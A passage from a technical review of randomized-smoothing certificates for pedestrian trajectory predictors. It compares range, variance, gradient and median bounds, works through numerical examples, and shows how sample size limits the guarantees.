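|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 m | 0.10 m | 3.47 m | 3.37 m |
| −10 to 10 m | −1.95 m | 5.49 m | 7.44 m |
| −20 to 20 m | −5.84 m | 9.37 m | 15.21 m |

Doubling the range from l to u roughly doubles the width of the bounds. If x and y both had the bounds in the middle row, the FBD would be 5.3 m, while a person walking at 1.25 m/s covers only 6 m in the forecast period. More noise narrows the bounds, but even with σ = 0.4 m, the largest value that Bahari and colleagues use, the middle row still runs from 0.03 to 3.85 m. As σ approaches zero, the bounds widen to the full range from l to u, and the certificate becomes useless.

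Chiang and colleagues point out that the width also depends on where the mean lies within the range. The bounds are widest when the mean is in the middle and narrow towards either end. With a range of −10 to 10 m, a smoothed forecast of 9 m has bounds of 7.48 and 9.68 m, less than a third of the width at 2 m. Object detectors therefore get looser bounds near the centre of the image. Pedestrians' positions are measured from the last observed one, so people who stand still or walk slowly get the widest boxes, even though their forecasts are probably among the most stable.

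### Cutting the forecasts to a range

Since a trajectory predictor has no built-in l and u, Bahari and colleagues supply them with a procedure they call adaptive clamping. They run the predictor on every path in the training set and record the smallest and largest value of each output coordinate as its l and u. A new path could still lead to a forecast outside these limits, so the program cuts every later output to the range before it takes the mean:

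clamped output = min(u, max(l, f(Xᵢ)))

The theorem still holds because the clamped predictor's output lies between l and u for every input, which is all the theorem requires. The certificate then applies to the clamped predictor. But the limits must be fixed before the path arrives. If the program took l and u from the hundred forecasts for the current path, a perturbed path would have different limits. The two means would then come from different functions, and the lemma would not connect them.

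Clamping does the most harm to forecasts that are unusual but correct. Suppose someone runs for a bus at 3 m/s, and the predictor correctly forecasts a final position 14.4 m ahead. With an upper limit of 10 m, the clamped forecast is 4.4 m short. The box cannot extend past 10 m either, so the runner will end up outside it. If the forecasts for all the noisy copies exceed 10 m, their clamped mean is 10 m, q equals 1, and both bounds are 10 m. The box then has no width in this direction, so the FBD makes a badly wrong forecast look perfectly stable, although Certified-FDE reflects the error.

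Clamping can also change the direction of a forecast, since it treats x and y separately. If a runner is forecast to reach the point (12, 8), clamping reduces x to 10 m and leaves y unchanged, which turns the forecast by about 5 degrees. Clamping also affects people whose forecasts lie just inside the limit. Some of the noisy copies will produce forecasts beyond the limit, and cutting these while leaving the shorter ones unchanged makes the mean forecast shorter.

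Because l and u are the most extreme predictions on the training set, one erratic forecast there can widen the bounds for every later pedestrian. Adding training paths can widen the range between l and u but never narrow it. A developer could choose tighter limits, for instance by ignoring the most extreme 1 per cent of training forecasts. The theorem would still hold, but the program would clip more correct forecasts. Bahari and colleagues found that median smoothing, which needs no limits, gave considerably smaller boxes than the mean.

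### Using the variance instead of the range

A tighter bound on the mean must account for how closely the sampled forecasts agree. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2020) does this for classifiers' confidence scores. It estimates the whole distribution of scores from the samples, then calculates how much probability a perturbation could move from high scores to low ones. The same idea would work for clamped forecasts, but it would still require a range, because no finite sample can rule out a few extreme outputs.

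Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, replace the range with the variance of the base predictor's outputs under noise, C. Their first certificate is

|f̃(X + r) − f̃(X)| ≤ √C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)

for every r of length at most R. They derive it by searching all functions with variance C for the one whose mean shifts the most, but there is a shorter route. A perturbation changes how likely each noisy copy is. Let w be the probability density of a copy around X + r divided by its density around X. The shift of the mean is then

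f̃(X + r) − f̃(X) = E[(f(X + ε) − f̃(X)) · (w − 1)]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product cannot exceed the product of the two factors' root mean squares. Here, these are the standard deviation of the forecasts, √C, and the standard deviation of w, which is √(exp(‖r‖²/σ²) − 1) for Gaussian noise. The worst case is a predictor whose output rises in proportion to w, so it follows an exponential curve in the direction of r instead of a step.

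In the running example, suppose the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 m. With R/σ = 0.5, the second factor is 0.533, so the mean can shift by at most 0.27 m. The bounds are now 1.73 and 2.27 m, an interval about a fourteenth as wide as the one derived from the range. If the same holds for y, the FBD falls from 5.3 m to 0.38 m. The variance bound remains narrower than the range bound until the standard deviation reaches about 7 m, which would require forecasts scattered over most of the range.

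The predictor that repeats the last observed step twelve times provides a check on the variance certificate, because the predictor's true worst case is known. Under noise of σ = 0.2 m, its final x-coordinate has a standard deviation of 3.54 m, so the certificate bounds the shift at 1.89 m. The largest shift that a perturbation of 0.1 m can cause is 1.77 m, so the certificate is only 7 per cent too wide, even though the predictor's output is unbounded.

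### Adding the gradient

Forecasts for noisy copies can vary because the output rises steadily in one direction of the input, or because it bends and jumps without any overall slope. The variance does not distinguish between the two, but a small perturbation moves the mean mainly through the slope. Zhang and Frank therefore add the gradient of the smoothed predictor, G, which lists how fast the mean changes with each input coordinate. They prove that a slope of length ‖G‖ accounts for σ²‖G‖² of the variance and that the total variance can never be smaller than this. The bound on the shift becomes

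R · ‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

The first term is the shift due to the slope, and it is largest when the perturbation points along the gradient. The second term is the most that the remaining variance can add. For R/σ = 0.5, its last factor is 0.18, compared with 0.53 in the certificate without the gradient.

With a standard deviation of 0.5 m and σ = 0.2 m, ‖G‖ can be at most 2.5 metres of output per metre of input. If ‖G‖ is 2, the bound is 0.26 m, barely below the 0.27 m from the variance alone. If it is 1, the bound is 0.18 m, and if it is zero, the bound is 0.09 m. Using the gradient therefore tightens the bound most when the forecasts vary a lot but have little overall slope. For the predictor that repeats the last step, the slope accounts for all of the variance, so the second term is zero and the bound equals the true worst case of 1.77 m.

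Computing G does not require access to the network's internals. By a result known as Stein's lemma,

G = E[f(X + ε) · ε] / σ²

so a program can estimate the gradient from the same noisy copies and forecasts that it uses for the mean. The bound needs only the gradient's length, not its direction.

### Results on images

Zhang and Frank tested their certificates mainly on images, with models that output a single number. In the first task, a network estimates the rotation, in degrees, of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. In the second, a network estimates a person's age from a photograph. For 100 test images per task, they computed the largest perturbation that they could prove would change the output by no more than 10 degrees for rotation or 6 years for age.

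Both outputs have natural limits, which the certificates in these tests use. One version of the certificate combines the range, the mean and the variance, and the other adds the gradient. The tests compare both versions with α-smoothing, which discards the most extreme outputs before averaging. For each method, the table gives the average certified radius at the best noise level. The radius is measured as the Euclidean length of all changes in pixel values.

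| Task | Range, mean and variance | The same plus gradient | α-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit rotation | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.120 |
| Age | 1.651 | 2.152 | 0.817 |

On digit rotation, using the gradient more than doubled the new certificate's radius. Without the gradient, the certificate was worse than α-smoothing. With it, the radius was larger than α-smoothing's for 94 of the 100 digits. The gradient version also certified 95 per cent of the digits at a radius of 0.15 with an estimate within 10 degrees of the truth, compared with 39 per cent for α-smoothing and 2 per cent for the version without the gradient. One reason is that the gradient version still worked with strong noise. Its best σ was 0.75, whereas α-smoothing certified nothing at σ = 0.5 or above.

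Zhang and Frank set both methods to a "success probability" of 0.9, but the term means something different for each, so the results are not quite comparable. It is the confidence in the estimates of C and G for their own method, and the probability that an output stays within the tolerance for α-smoothing. They also chose the noise levels by the average radius on the test images, which somewhat inflates every method's results.

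A trajectory predictor without clamping would need the version that uses no range. Zhang and Frank tested this version on three artificial functions whose true worst case they could compute. Its average certified radius was larger than that of α-smoothing in all six comparisons, ranging from 8 per cent larger to more than twice as large, and no certified radius exceeded the true one.

### Estimating the variance and the gradient

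Zhang and Frank estimate C and ‖G‖ from samples and compute a confidence interval for each. They use the upper end of the interval for C and, for ‖G‖, whichever value in its interval gives the widest bound. The intervals assume that the estimates are approximately normally distributed, an approximation that becomes accurate only as the number of samples grows. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that the result is therefore not strictly guaranteed for a finite sample, although they found the approximation highly accurate from about 10,000 samples.

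With fewer samples, this can fail when outliers are rare. Suppose 99 per cent of the forecasts scatter around 2 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the other 1 per cent land at 10 m. The true standard deviation is 0.94 m, so the correct variance bound is 0.50 m. A sample of 100 forecasts has a 37 per cent chance of containing no outlier, and the program would then certify a shift of roughly 0.3 m. Clamping limits how far away an outlier can be, so C can be given a strict upper limit, but the bound then depends on the clamping range again.

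Zhang and Frank also attacked their smoothed digit model at σ = 0.5 to look for wrong certificates. For most images, the smallest successful attack was two to five times the certified radius, so the certificates were conservative. For two of the 100 images, however, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, in one case at only 0.39 times that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute these failures to estimation error and consider 2 per cent consistent with their confidence level. The true share of wrong certificates may be higher, because an attack does not find every failure. But the attack also had to estimate the smoothed output, so one of the apparent failures could be a sampling error.

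### Applying the certificates to trajectories

Zhang and Frank prove their results for models with a single output. A predicted trajectory has 24 coordinates, and one could certify each separately, as Bahari and colleagues do with the range. This would require estimating 24 variances and 24 gradient lengths for every forecast. If all 48 intervals have to be correct at the same time, each needs a much higher confidence level, which widens the bounds or requires more samples. The input path has only 18 coordinates, compared with 784 pixels in the image tests, so estimating each gradient's length would take fewer samples. Still, Bahari and colleagues use only 100 copies, far fewer than the 5,000 or more in Zhang and Frank's experiments.

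As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an application. The 2026 trajectory certificates by Zhang and colleagues (TrajRS) and Figueiredo and colleagues both use the probability that forecasts fall within a given region, not their variance or gradient. The width of the variance and gradient bounds for a real trajectory predictor would depend mostly on how much its forecasts vary under noise, which can differ greatly between predictors.

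## Taking the middle prediction: the median and its bound

Any bound on the mean requires a limit on how extreme the forecasts can be, through either an output range or a variance. A bound on the median needs no such limit because the median depends only on the order of the forecasts. In an example from *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026), the median of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 7 is 1, and it stays 1 if any larger number replaces the 7.

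In median smoothing, the smoothed predictor returns the middle value of the base predictor's forecasts under noise, separately for each coordinate. Chiang and colleagues introduced it as one case of percentile smoothing, which can return any percentile of the forecasts. Write Q(p, X) for the value with a share p of the forecasts for the noisy copies of X at or below it. The median is then

f̃(X) = Q(0.5, X)

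If the outputs can take only a few distinct values, several numbers may fit the definition of a percentile, or none may. Chiang and colleagues therefore define a lower and an upper version of each percentile, and use the lower one for lower bounds and the upper one for upper bounds. The two versions are the same when the outputs vary continuously.

### The proof

The proof turns a question about a value in metres into a series of yes-or-no questions, so that the lemma for the mean applies. As before, it treats one output coordinate at a time and assumes the percentiles are known exactly.

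1. Pick a threshold t and give each forecast a score of 1 if it lies at or below t and 0 if it lies above. The mean score is the share of forecasts at or below t.
2. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the Lipschitz lemma holds for them. A perturbation of length R or less changes Φ⁻¹ of this share by at most R/σ.
3. Now set t to Q(Φ(R/σ), X). For the noisy copies of X, the share of forecasts at or below t is Φ(R/σ), and Φ⁻¹ of this share is R/σ.
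4. After the perturbation, Φ⁻¹ of the share is still at least R/σ − R/σ = 0, so the share is at least Φ(0), or one half. If at least half of the forecasts lie at or below t, the median cannot lie above t.

The same argument in the other direction gives the lower bound. Together, they are

Q(Φ(−R/σ), X) ≤ f̃(X + r) ≤ Q(Φ(R/σ), X) for every r with ‖r‖ ≤ R

The proof never uses a lowest or highest forecast. The lemma still needs a range, but the proof applies it to the scores, which are always 0 or 1 however far apart the forecasts are. Median smoothing therefore doesn't need clamping, and Bahari and colleagues clamp only when they use the mean.

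The result extends to other percentiles p, with the percentiles Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ) as bounds. For example, if R/σ = 0.5, the 90th percentile of the forecasts after a perturbation lies between the original 78th and 96th percentiles.

### From percentiles to metres

The ratio R/σ determines which percentiles bound the median, and the forecasts determine how far apart those percentiles are in metres. The table gives the percentiles for R = 0.1 m. Its last column converts them to metres for normally distributed forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.5 m.

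| σ | R/σ | Lower percentile | Upper percentile | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 m | 1.25 | 10.6 | 89.4 | 0.63 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.5 | 30.9 | 69.1 | 0.25 m |
| 0.4 m | 0.25 | 40.1 | 59.9 | 0.13 m |

If the forecasts are normally distributed, the median can shift by at most their standard deviation times R/σ. If they centre on 2 m and σ is 0.2 m, the certified bounds are 1.75 and 2.25 m. The range formula for the mean gave bounds of −1.95 and 5.49 m for a smoothed forecast of 2 m with outputs between −10 and 10 m.

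The last column keeps the spread of the forecasts fixed at 0.5 m, but more noise usually increases it. For a linear predictor, this increase exactly offsets the decrease in R/σ. For the predictor that repeats the last observed step twelve times, the largest shift the bound allows at σ = 0.2 m is 1.77 m, which is the true worst case. At σ = 0.4 m, the standard deviation of the forecasts doubles and R/σ halves, so the result is again 1.77 m. Narrower bounds therefore cannot be derived from the percentiles alone. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing leaves a linear classifier's decisions unchanged and that its certified radius equals the exact distance to the decision boundary at any σ.

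Real models are probably less sensitive than this worst case. Chiang and colleagues tested median smoothing on YOLOv3, an object detector, with a radius of 0.36 and σ = 0.25, so their bounds were roughly the 7th and 93rd percentiles. Smoothing lowered average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 48.7 per cent to 31.9 per cent, and the guaranteed minimum under perturbation was only 4.2 per cent. Yet an attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1 per cent. They concluded that the bound was probably quite loose. However, the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each step from five noisy samples, so a stronger one might have done more damage.

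### Outliers and split forecasts

If 1 per cent of the forecasts in the example land at 50 m instead of near 2 m, the median rises by less than a centimetre. Its upper bound rises by about one centimetre, because the 69.1th percentile of all forecasts is now the 69.8th percentile of the normal ones. Both increases would be the same if the outliers landed at 500 m.

This protection has a limit that depends on σ. Outliers determine the upper bound once their share of the forecasts exceeds 100 per cent minus the upper percentile. This threshold is 30.9 per cent at σ = 0.2 m but only 10.6 per cent at σ = 0.08 m, so with little noise, a fairly small group of outliers can determine the size of the box.

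The same mechanism produces very wide bounds when the forecasts split into two groups. Suppose a person may turn left or right, and let y be their final sideways position, with left positive. 55 per cent of the forecasts scatter around 3 m and 45 per cent around −3 m, each group with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The median lies in the left group, at 2.6 m. With σ = 0.2 m, the 30.9th percentile falls in the right group and the 69.1th in the left, so the bounds are −2.85 and 2.95 m. They span the whole gap between the groups, where hardly any forecasts end.

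These bounds are wide because the left group has such a small majority that a perturbation could turn it into a minority, and the median would then jump to the other side. The formula for classifiers guarantees that a 55 per cent majority will survive only perturbations of up to 2.5 centimetres. If 75 per cent of the forecasts go left, the guarantee extends to 13 centimetres, and the bounds narrow to 2.58 and 3.07 m. A small change in the split can therefore reduce the width of the box from nearly six metres to half a metre.

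For the 55–45 split, the mean can have narrower bounds than the median. The mean lies at 0.3 m, close to straight ahead, and the variance certificate limits its shift to 1.6 m in either direction, so its interval is 3.2 m wide, compared with 5.8 m for the median. But almost none of the forecasts follow the mean path, while the median matches one of the two turns.

### Combining the medians of separate coordinates

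Chiang and colleagues say that one advantage of percentile smoothing is that it always returns an output the base model can produce. If a detector predicts two different boxes for an object, they write, the median selects one instead of blending them. This is true of a single coordinate. It is also true of a whole box or path if there are only two different predictions and one has a majority. With three or more, the medians of different coordinates can come from different predictions.

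Suppose a third of the forecasts have a pedestrian walking 6 m straight ahead to (6, 0), a third have them turning left to (0, 6) and a third have them turning right to (0, −6). The x-coordinates are 6, 0 and 0, and the y-coordinates are 0, 6 and −6, so both medians are 0. The smoothed forecast is therefore (0, 0), which has the pedestrian standing still, although every original forecast has them walking 6 m.

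The certificate does not always reveal the problem. With σ = 0.2 m, the bounds enclose a 6 by 12 m box that contains all three outcomes. With σ = 0.4 m and the same split, both percentiles are zero in both coordinates, so the box shrinks to a single point and the certified forecast is wrong in all three cases.

Similar mixing can happen over time. If three equally common forecasts each contain a brief sidestep at a different moment, then at every step at least two of them are on the straight line, so the median path is straight.

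The result also depends on the direction of the axes. If the axes in the first example turn by 45 degrees, the median of the same three forecasts becomes (6, 0) in the old coordinates, so the smoothed forecast now has the person walking straight ahead. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) proves that the mean does not have this defect, since rotating all the points rotates their mean. EqMotion is designed so that rotating the observed path rotates its forecast by the same angle, but median smoothing generally removes this property.

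According to *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* (2019), Hayford used separate medians of geographical coordinates in 1902 to find an approximate centre of the population of the United States. Others soon recognised that the answer depended on the coordinate system and looked for alternatives. The best-known alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data points. It doesn't depend on the axes, but in the example it lies at about (3.5, 0), where again none of the forecasts end. The proof above also wouldn't cover the geometric median, because the proof relies on sorting single numbers.

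Experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that reducing several possible futures to one can be dangerous. They compared the mean with α-smoothing, which trims a share α from each end and becomes the median as α approaches one half. In 200 situations from L-GAP, the self-driving car proceeded if the smoothed predictor gave a probability above 95 per cent that the other driver would wait instead of turning left. The car proceeded and the other driver turned in 7.5 per cent of situations with the mean and in 16.5 per cent with α-smoothing. Smoothing each group of similar forecasts separately reduced the share to 2.5 per cent.

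Figueiredo and colleagues explain that the mean and α-smoothing often gave very confident predictions of the other driver's behaviour because they had merged the two possibilities. Trimming probably made this worse by discarding the less common behaviour. The researchers did not test the pure median, which discards even more and so seems likely to have the same weakness. Bahari and colleagues reduce the problem for predictors with several modes by smoothing each mode separately. This helps only if each mode describes the same behaviour across noisy copies.

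### Too little noise and too much

Bahari and colleagues describe the extremes of the trade-off between accuracy and narrow bounds. At σ = 0, the smoothed predictor gives much the same output as the base predictor, and the bounds are trivial. In the March 2024 version, they also explain that infinite noise makes the predictor return the same values for every input, with the tightest possible bounds.

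A small σ is a problem for the median because the required percentiles move towards 0 and 100. At σ = 0.04 m, the lower bound is the 0.6th percentile. At σ = 0.02 m, only about one forecast in 3.5 million lies below the lower bound, so the program cannot locate it with a hundred noisy copies and has no useful bound to report. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes the same effect for a classifier with a straight boundary. For an image at distance 1 from the boundary, the exact radius is 1 at every noise level, but the radius computed from samples falls towards zero when σ is very small.

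With unlimited samples, the median's bounds would remain nontrivial as σ approached zero. For a continuous predictor, they would approach the lowest and highest forecasts that the base predictor gives for any perturbation of size up to R. This is because, for small σ, the share of forecasts outside each bound, Φ(−R/σ), is exactly the probability that the noise moves a copy of the input at least R in a particular direction. These limits would be useful to a developer, but the number of samples needed to estimate them grows very rapidly as σ shrinks. By contrast, the range formula for the mean becomes trivial even when the mean is known exactly.

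Large values of σ make sampling easier but the results more misleading. In a one-pedestrian example in their supplement, Bahari and colleagues judge σ = 0.16 m to be a good balance, while σ = 0.32 m gives tighter bounds but a less accurate forecast. They explain that strong noise overwhelms the input, so the median of the noisy input approaches that of the noise, which is zero. This can't be quite right, because the program adds the noise to the observed path, so the noisy copies stay centred on that path however strong the noise is. A linear predictor would return the same median forecast at σ = 10 m as at σ = 0.1 m. If a neural network's forecasts become nearly constant, the more likely reason is that the network or the denoiser responds less and less to an input unlike anything in its training data.

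Excessive noise is easier to notice when smoothing a classifier than when smoothing a trajectory predictor. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that increasing σ enlarges a classifier's certified radius at first, but also shrinks the region of inputs that the smoothed classifier assigns to a narrow or enclosed class. Eventually the region disappears and the radius drops to zero. In the paper's experiments, the average radius stopped growing somewhere between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. The certified box around a forecast, however, keeps shrinking as the predictor stops responding to its input, so the width of the bounds alone is not enough to choose σ.

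### Mean and median on recorded pedestrians

Bahari and colleagues compared median and mean smoothing on TrajNet++ with four predictors. Social-Force is a set of rules that treats pedestrians as particles that attract and repel each other. D-Pool, AutoBot and EqMotion are neural networks. For each predictor, they varied the noise level σ in equal steps from 0.08 to 0.4 m and plotted the FDE against the FBD, with one curve for the median, one for the mean, and a point on each curve for every noise level.

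The median gave considerably smaller boxes than the mean, and Bahari and colleagues used only the median from then on. At the smallest σ, the median's FDE was 1 to 6 per cent above the original model's. More noise made the boxes smaller and the errors larger for every predictor. EqMotion needed σ = 0.28 m to reach an FBD of 0.72 m, and at that σ the bounds are the 36th and 64th percentiles.

The published figures for EqMotion with a denoiser are enough to roughly reconstruct its curve. The last column approximates Certified-FDE by adding the FDE and the FBD.

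| FDE | FBD | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 m | 0.99 m | 2.12 m |
| 1.2 m | 0.78 m | 1.98 m |
| 1.3 m | 0.65 m | 1.95 m |
| 1.4 m | 0.57 m | 1.97 m |

The first 7 centimetres of additional error reduce the half-diameter by 21 centimetres, but the last 10 reduce it by only 8, so the guaranteed worst case stops improving and may even get slightly worse. By interpolation, the setting with an FBD of 0.72 m has an FDE of about 1.25 m, roughly 11 per cent above the original model's 1.12 m. The loss of 1 to 6 per cent therefore applies to the widest boxes on the curve, and noticeably smaller boxes have a larger loss.

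Bahari and colleagues also used the median to compare the predictors with each other.

| Predictor | FDE before smoothing | FDE after smoothing | Certified-FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 m | 1.26 m | 2.27 m |
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m |

EqMotion has the lowest error, but D-Pool has the lowest Certified-FDE, so the most accurate model is not necessarily the most robust. Chiang and colleagues found something similar with object detectors, where two models that outperformed YOLOv3 before smoothing had less than half its certified precision afterwards.

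For trajectories, however, the evidence is weak. The three neural networks differ by only 7 centimetres in Certified-FDE, and the comparison may not use the same σ for each. D-Pool's FDE rose by 8 per cent, more than the 6 per cent maximum that Bahari and colleagues give for the smallest σ, so its figures must come from a larger σ. With a different σ, EqMotion might have had the lowest Certified-FDE.

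The two versions of the paper also differ on D-Pool. In the 2024 version, at an FDE of 1.21 m, D-Pool had an FBD of 1.1 m, against 0.76 m for AutoBot and 0.77 m for EqMotion. According to the 2025 version, D-Pool has smaller bounds than the other two whenever the FDE is below 1.25 m. The change of denoiser could explain the difference, but the three networks' figures in the table above stayed the same. The result for Social-Force is more reliable. It had the largest boxes, which Bahari and colleagues attribute to its strong sensitivity to input changes.

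### Why the mean had larger boxes

Bahari and colleagues suggest that the median probably did better because trajectory predictors react strongly to noise and produce diverse forecasts, and outliers affect the mean more than the median. They did not test this explanation. The other possible explanation is the range formula they used for the mean, which does not account for how closely the forecasts agree.

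The earlier example lets us tell the two explanations apart, because its forecasts are normally distributed, with no unusual outliers and a mean equal to the median. The bounds on the median are 0.5 m apart, while the range formula puts the bounds on the mean 7.44 m apart, about fifteen times as far. Outliers therefore cannot explain the difference in this example.

For a forecast in the middle of the clamping range and σ = 0.28 m, the range formula for the mean matches the median's FBD of 0.72 m only if the limits l and u are about 3.7 m apart in both coordinates. A person walking at 1.25 m/s covers 6 m in the forecast period, and people in the training data walk in various directions, so the actual range must be much larger for most data of this kind. With such a range, the formula alone makes the mean's boxes larger than the median's.

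*CROP* (2021) reports a similar result in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by collecting rewards. It derives bounds on the total reward under perturbed observations and finds that a percentile bound is tighter than a bound on the mean. It attributes the looseness of the mean bound to a general-purpose Lipschitz estimate, which ignores the particular algorithm.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids this estimate while keeping the mean. It takes the share of rewards below every possible threshold, shifts each share by the same rule as in the median proof, and calculates the mean from the shifted shares. For the normally distributed forecasts, this moves the whole distribution by 0.25 m in either direction. The mean then has exactly the same bounds as the median, which removes the fifteenfold difference.

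Outliers affect the bound on the mean once the formula takes the distribution into account. Suppose that 1 per cent of the forecasts lie at 10 m, the upper clamping limit, and the rest around 2 m as before. A perturbation could raise the share of outliers to 3.4 per cent. The upper bound on the mean would then be about 0.4 m above the mean, compared with 0.25 m for the median.

Both explanations may therefore be partly right, but the range formula probably accounts for most of the difference that Bahari and colleagues observed. They don't publish the clamping limits or a bound on the mean computed another way. Their experiment is a good reason to prefer the median to a mean whose bound is computed from the clamping range. But a mean whose bound is computed from the whole distribution of forecasts might do nearly as well as the median, at least for predictors that rarely produce outliers.

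## What a limited number of samples can guarantee

The theorems for the mean and the median use the distribution of forecasts under all possible noise, but a program has to estimate that distribution from the n forecasts it has drawn. With σ = 0.08 m and R = 0.1 m, the upper bound on the median is the 89.4th percentile of the forecasts. Given 100 forecasts, the obvious estimate is the 90th smallest. In 51 per cent of such samples, that forecast lies below the true percentile, and the theorem doesn't support a bound that low. A program that takes its bounds directly from the sample will make about half of them too narrow. Such a bound is unproven, though it may still hold in practice because few predictors are as sensitive as the worst case.

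### Choosing a forecast beyond the percentile

Chiang and colleagues correct for this by taking bounds from further out in the sorted sample. Their upper bound is an order statistic, the k-th smallest of the n forecasts, with k large enough that the bound is at or above the true percentile with a stated confidence.

The confidence follows from counting. Let q be the true percentile in metres and p the share of all forecasts below it, here 0.894. The k-th smallest forecast is at or above q exactly when at most k − 1 of the n forecasts fall below q. Each forecast falls below q with probability p, independently of the others, so their number has the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

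P(k-th smallest ≥ q) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k − 1

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i forecasts out of n. The program takes the smallest k for which the sum reaches the desired confidence. The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so it remains valid when the forecasts include outliers or split into groups. It also doesn't depend on the observed path, so a developer can compute k once and store it.

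On average, 10.6 of the 100 forecasts in the example lie above the true percentile. The table shows how often each candidate is too low.

| Forecast used as the upper bound | Chance that it is too low |
|---|---|
| 90th smallest | 50.9% |
| 94th | 8.6% |
| 95th | 4.0% |
| 98th | 0.12% |
| 99th | 0.018% |
| 100th (the largest) | 0.0014% |

A confidence of 95 per cent for this one bound requires the 95th smallest forecast. By symmetry, the lower bound requires the 6th smallest.

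Chiang and colleagues' printed formula is off by one, because it sums from 1 to k instead of from 0 to k − 1. In this example it would select the 94th forecast, whose true confidence is only 91.4 per cent. The error matters much less in their experiments, where they drew 2,000 noisy copies of each image and required 99.999 per cent confidence for each bound. That requirement moved their upper bound from the 92.5th percentile to about the 95th percentile of the sample. In the trajectory example, 100 copies cannot provide the same confidence, because even the largest forecast is too low in slightly more than one in 100,000 sets of 100 copies.

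### Confidence for the whole path

A forecast of 24 coordinates has 48 bounds, and the certified boxes are correct only if every bound is correct. Errors in the bounds are not independent, because all the bounds are computed from the same 100 forecasts and a person's position at one step is close to their position at the next. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a similar difficulty for classifiers. The confidence level can be controlled precisely when the radius is computed from one class probability, but using the top two requires extra caution because their estimates depend on each other.

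The chance that at least one bound is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, however the errors depend on one another. Dividing a total error of 5 per cent equally among the 48 bounds allows each a 0.05/48, or 0.104 per cent, chance of being wrong. An upper bound set at the 98th smallest forecast has a 0.116 per cent chance of being wrong, slightly above this limit. The program must therefore use the 99th smallest forecast for every upper bound and the 2nd smallest for every lower one.

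If only the box at the last step matters, there are four bounds, and the 97th of the 100 ranked forecasts is far enough out. With twenty modes, there are 960 bounds, and only the largest and smallest forecasts are far enough out.

### What more samples buy

The correction makes the boxes wider, and more samples reduce the extra width. In the earlier example, the forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the exact upper bound lies 0.63 m above the median. The table gives the order statistic needed for 95 per cent confidence and, in the last column, its typical distance from the median when all 48 bounds must hold at once.

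| Noisy copies | For one bound | For all 48 bounds | Distance, all 48 bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95th | 99th | 1.07 m |
| 1,000 | 911th | 924th | 0.71 m |
| 10,000 | 8,995th | 9,038th | 0.65 m |
| Unlimited | 89.4th percentile | 89.4th percentile | 0.63 m |

Sampling error adds 70 per cent to the size of the box with 100 copies and 14 per cent with 1,000. A larger σ doesn't remove this error. At σ = 0.2 m and the same spread of forecasts, the exact bound is 0.25 m from the median, but with 100 copies the bound has to use the 84th forecast, which is typically 0.49 m away.

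When n is large, a much higher confidence changes the bound very little. With 10,000 copies, reducing the total error probability from 5 per cent to one in a million raises the bound only from 0.65 m to about 0.67 m. In experiments, Cohen and colleagues (on classifiers) and Zhang and colleagues (on pedestrian paths) likewise found that the certified results changed little with the error probability.

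Bahari and colleagues measured an additional 0.03 seconds of computing time for 100 copies. If that time grew in proportion to the number of copies, 1,000 copies would add 0.3 seconds, which is most of the 0.4 seconds between two observed positions.

### The largest radius that n samples can certify

No order statistic lies further out than the largest forecast, and this sets a ceiling on R. All n forecasts fall below the percentile p with probability pⁿ, so the largest one is a valid upper bound with error probability α only if pⁿ ≤ α. Since p = Φ(R/σ), this means

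R ≤ σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

Cohen and colleagues obtained the same expression for classifiers. Even if all n noisy images receive the same class, a program can conclude only that the probability of this class is at least α^(1/n), and the certified radius stays finite although the true one may be infinite. For α = 0.001, the ceiling rises very slowly:

| Samples | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
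| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4σ needs about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives roughly 218,000.

If the total error probability across a trajectory's 48 bounds is limited to 5 per cent, the largest radius that can be certified with 100 noisy copies of the input is about 1.50σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. At σ = 0.08 m this limit is 0.12 m, just enough to certify a radius of 0.1 m. Certifying the same radius takes at least 1,103 copies at σ = 0.04 m and about 24 million at σ = 0.02 m.

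The published results for TrajRS show this ceiling. In one scene, Zhang and colleagues certified smoothed versions of the predictors Trajectron++ and MID with 1,000 samples, σ = 0.3 and an error probability of 0.001. The certified radius was 0.73 for both predictors at each of four tolerated errors between 2 and 5. The formula gives the same value if the program splits the error probability equally between the two sides of a confidence interval. These radii therefore reflect the number of samples and cannot show which predictor is more robust.

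### "Guaranteed" and "probabilistic"

Bahari and colleagues describe their bounds as guaranteed, but their published algorithm does not take a confidence level as input. It computes the bounds with the percentile formula, or with the range formula for the mean, and includes no correction for the limited number of copies. The released code may include a correction that the paper leaves out.

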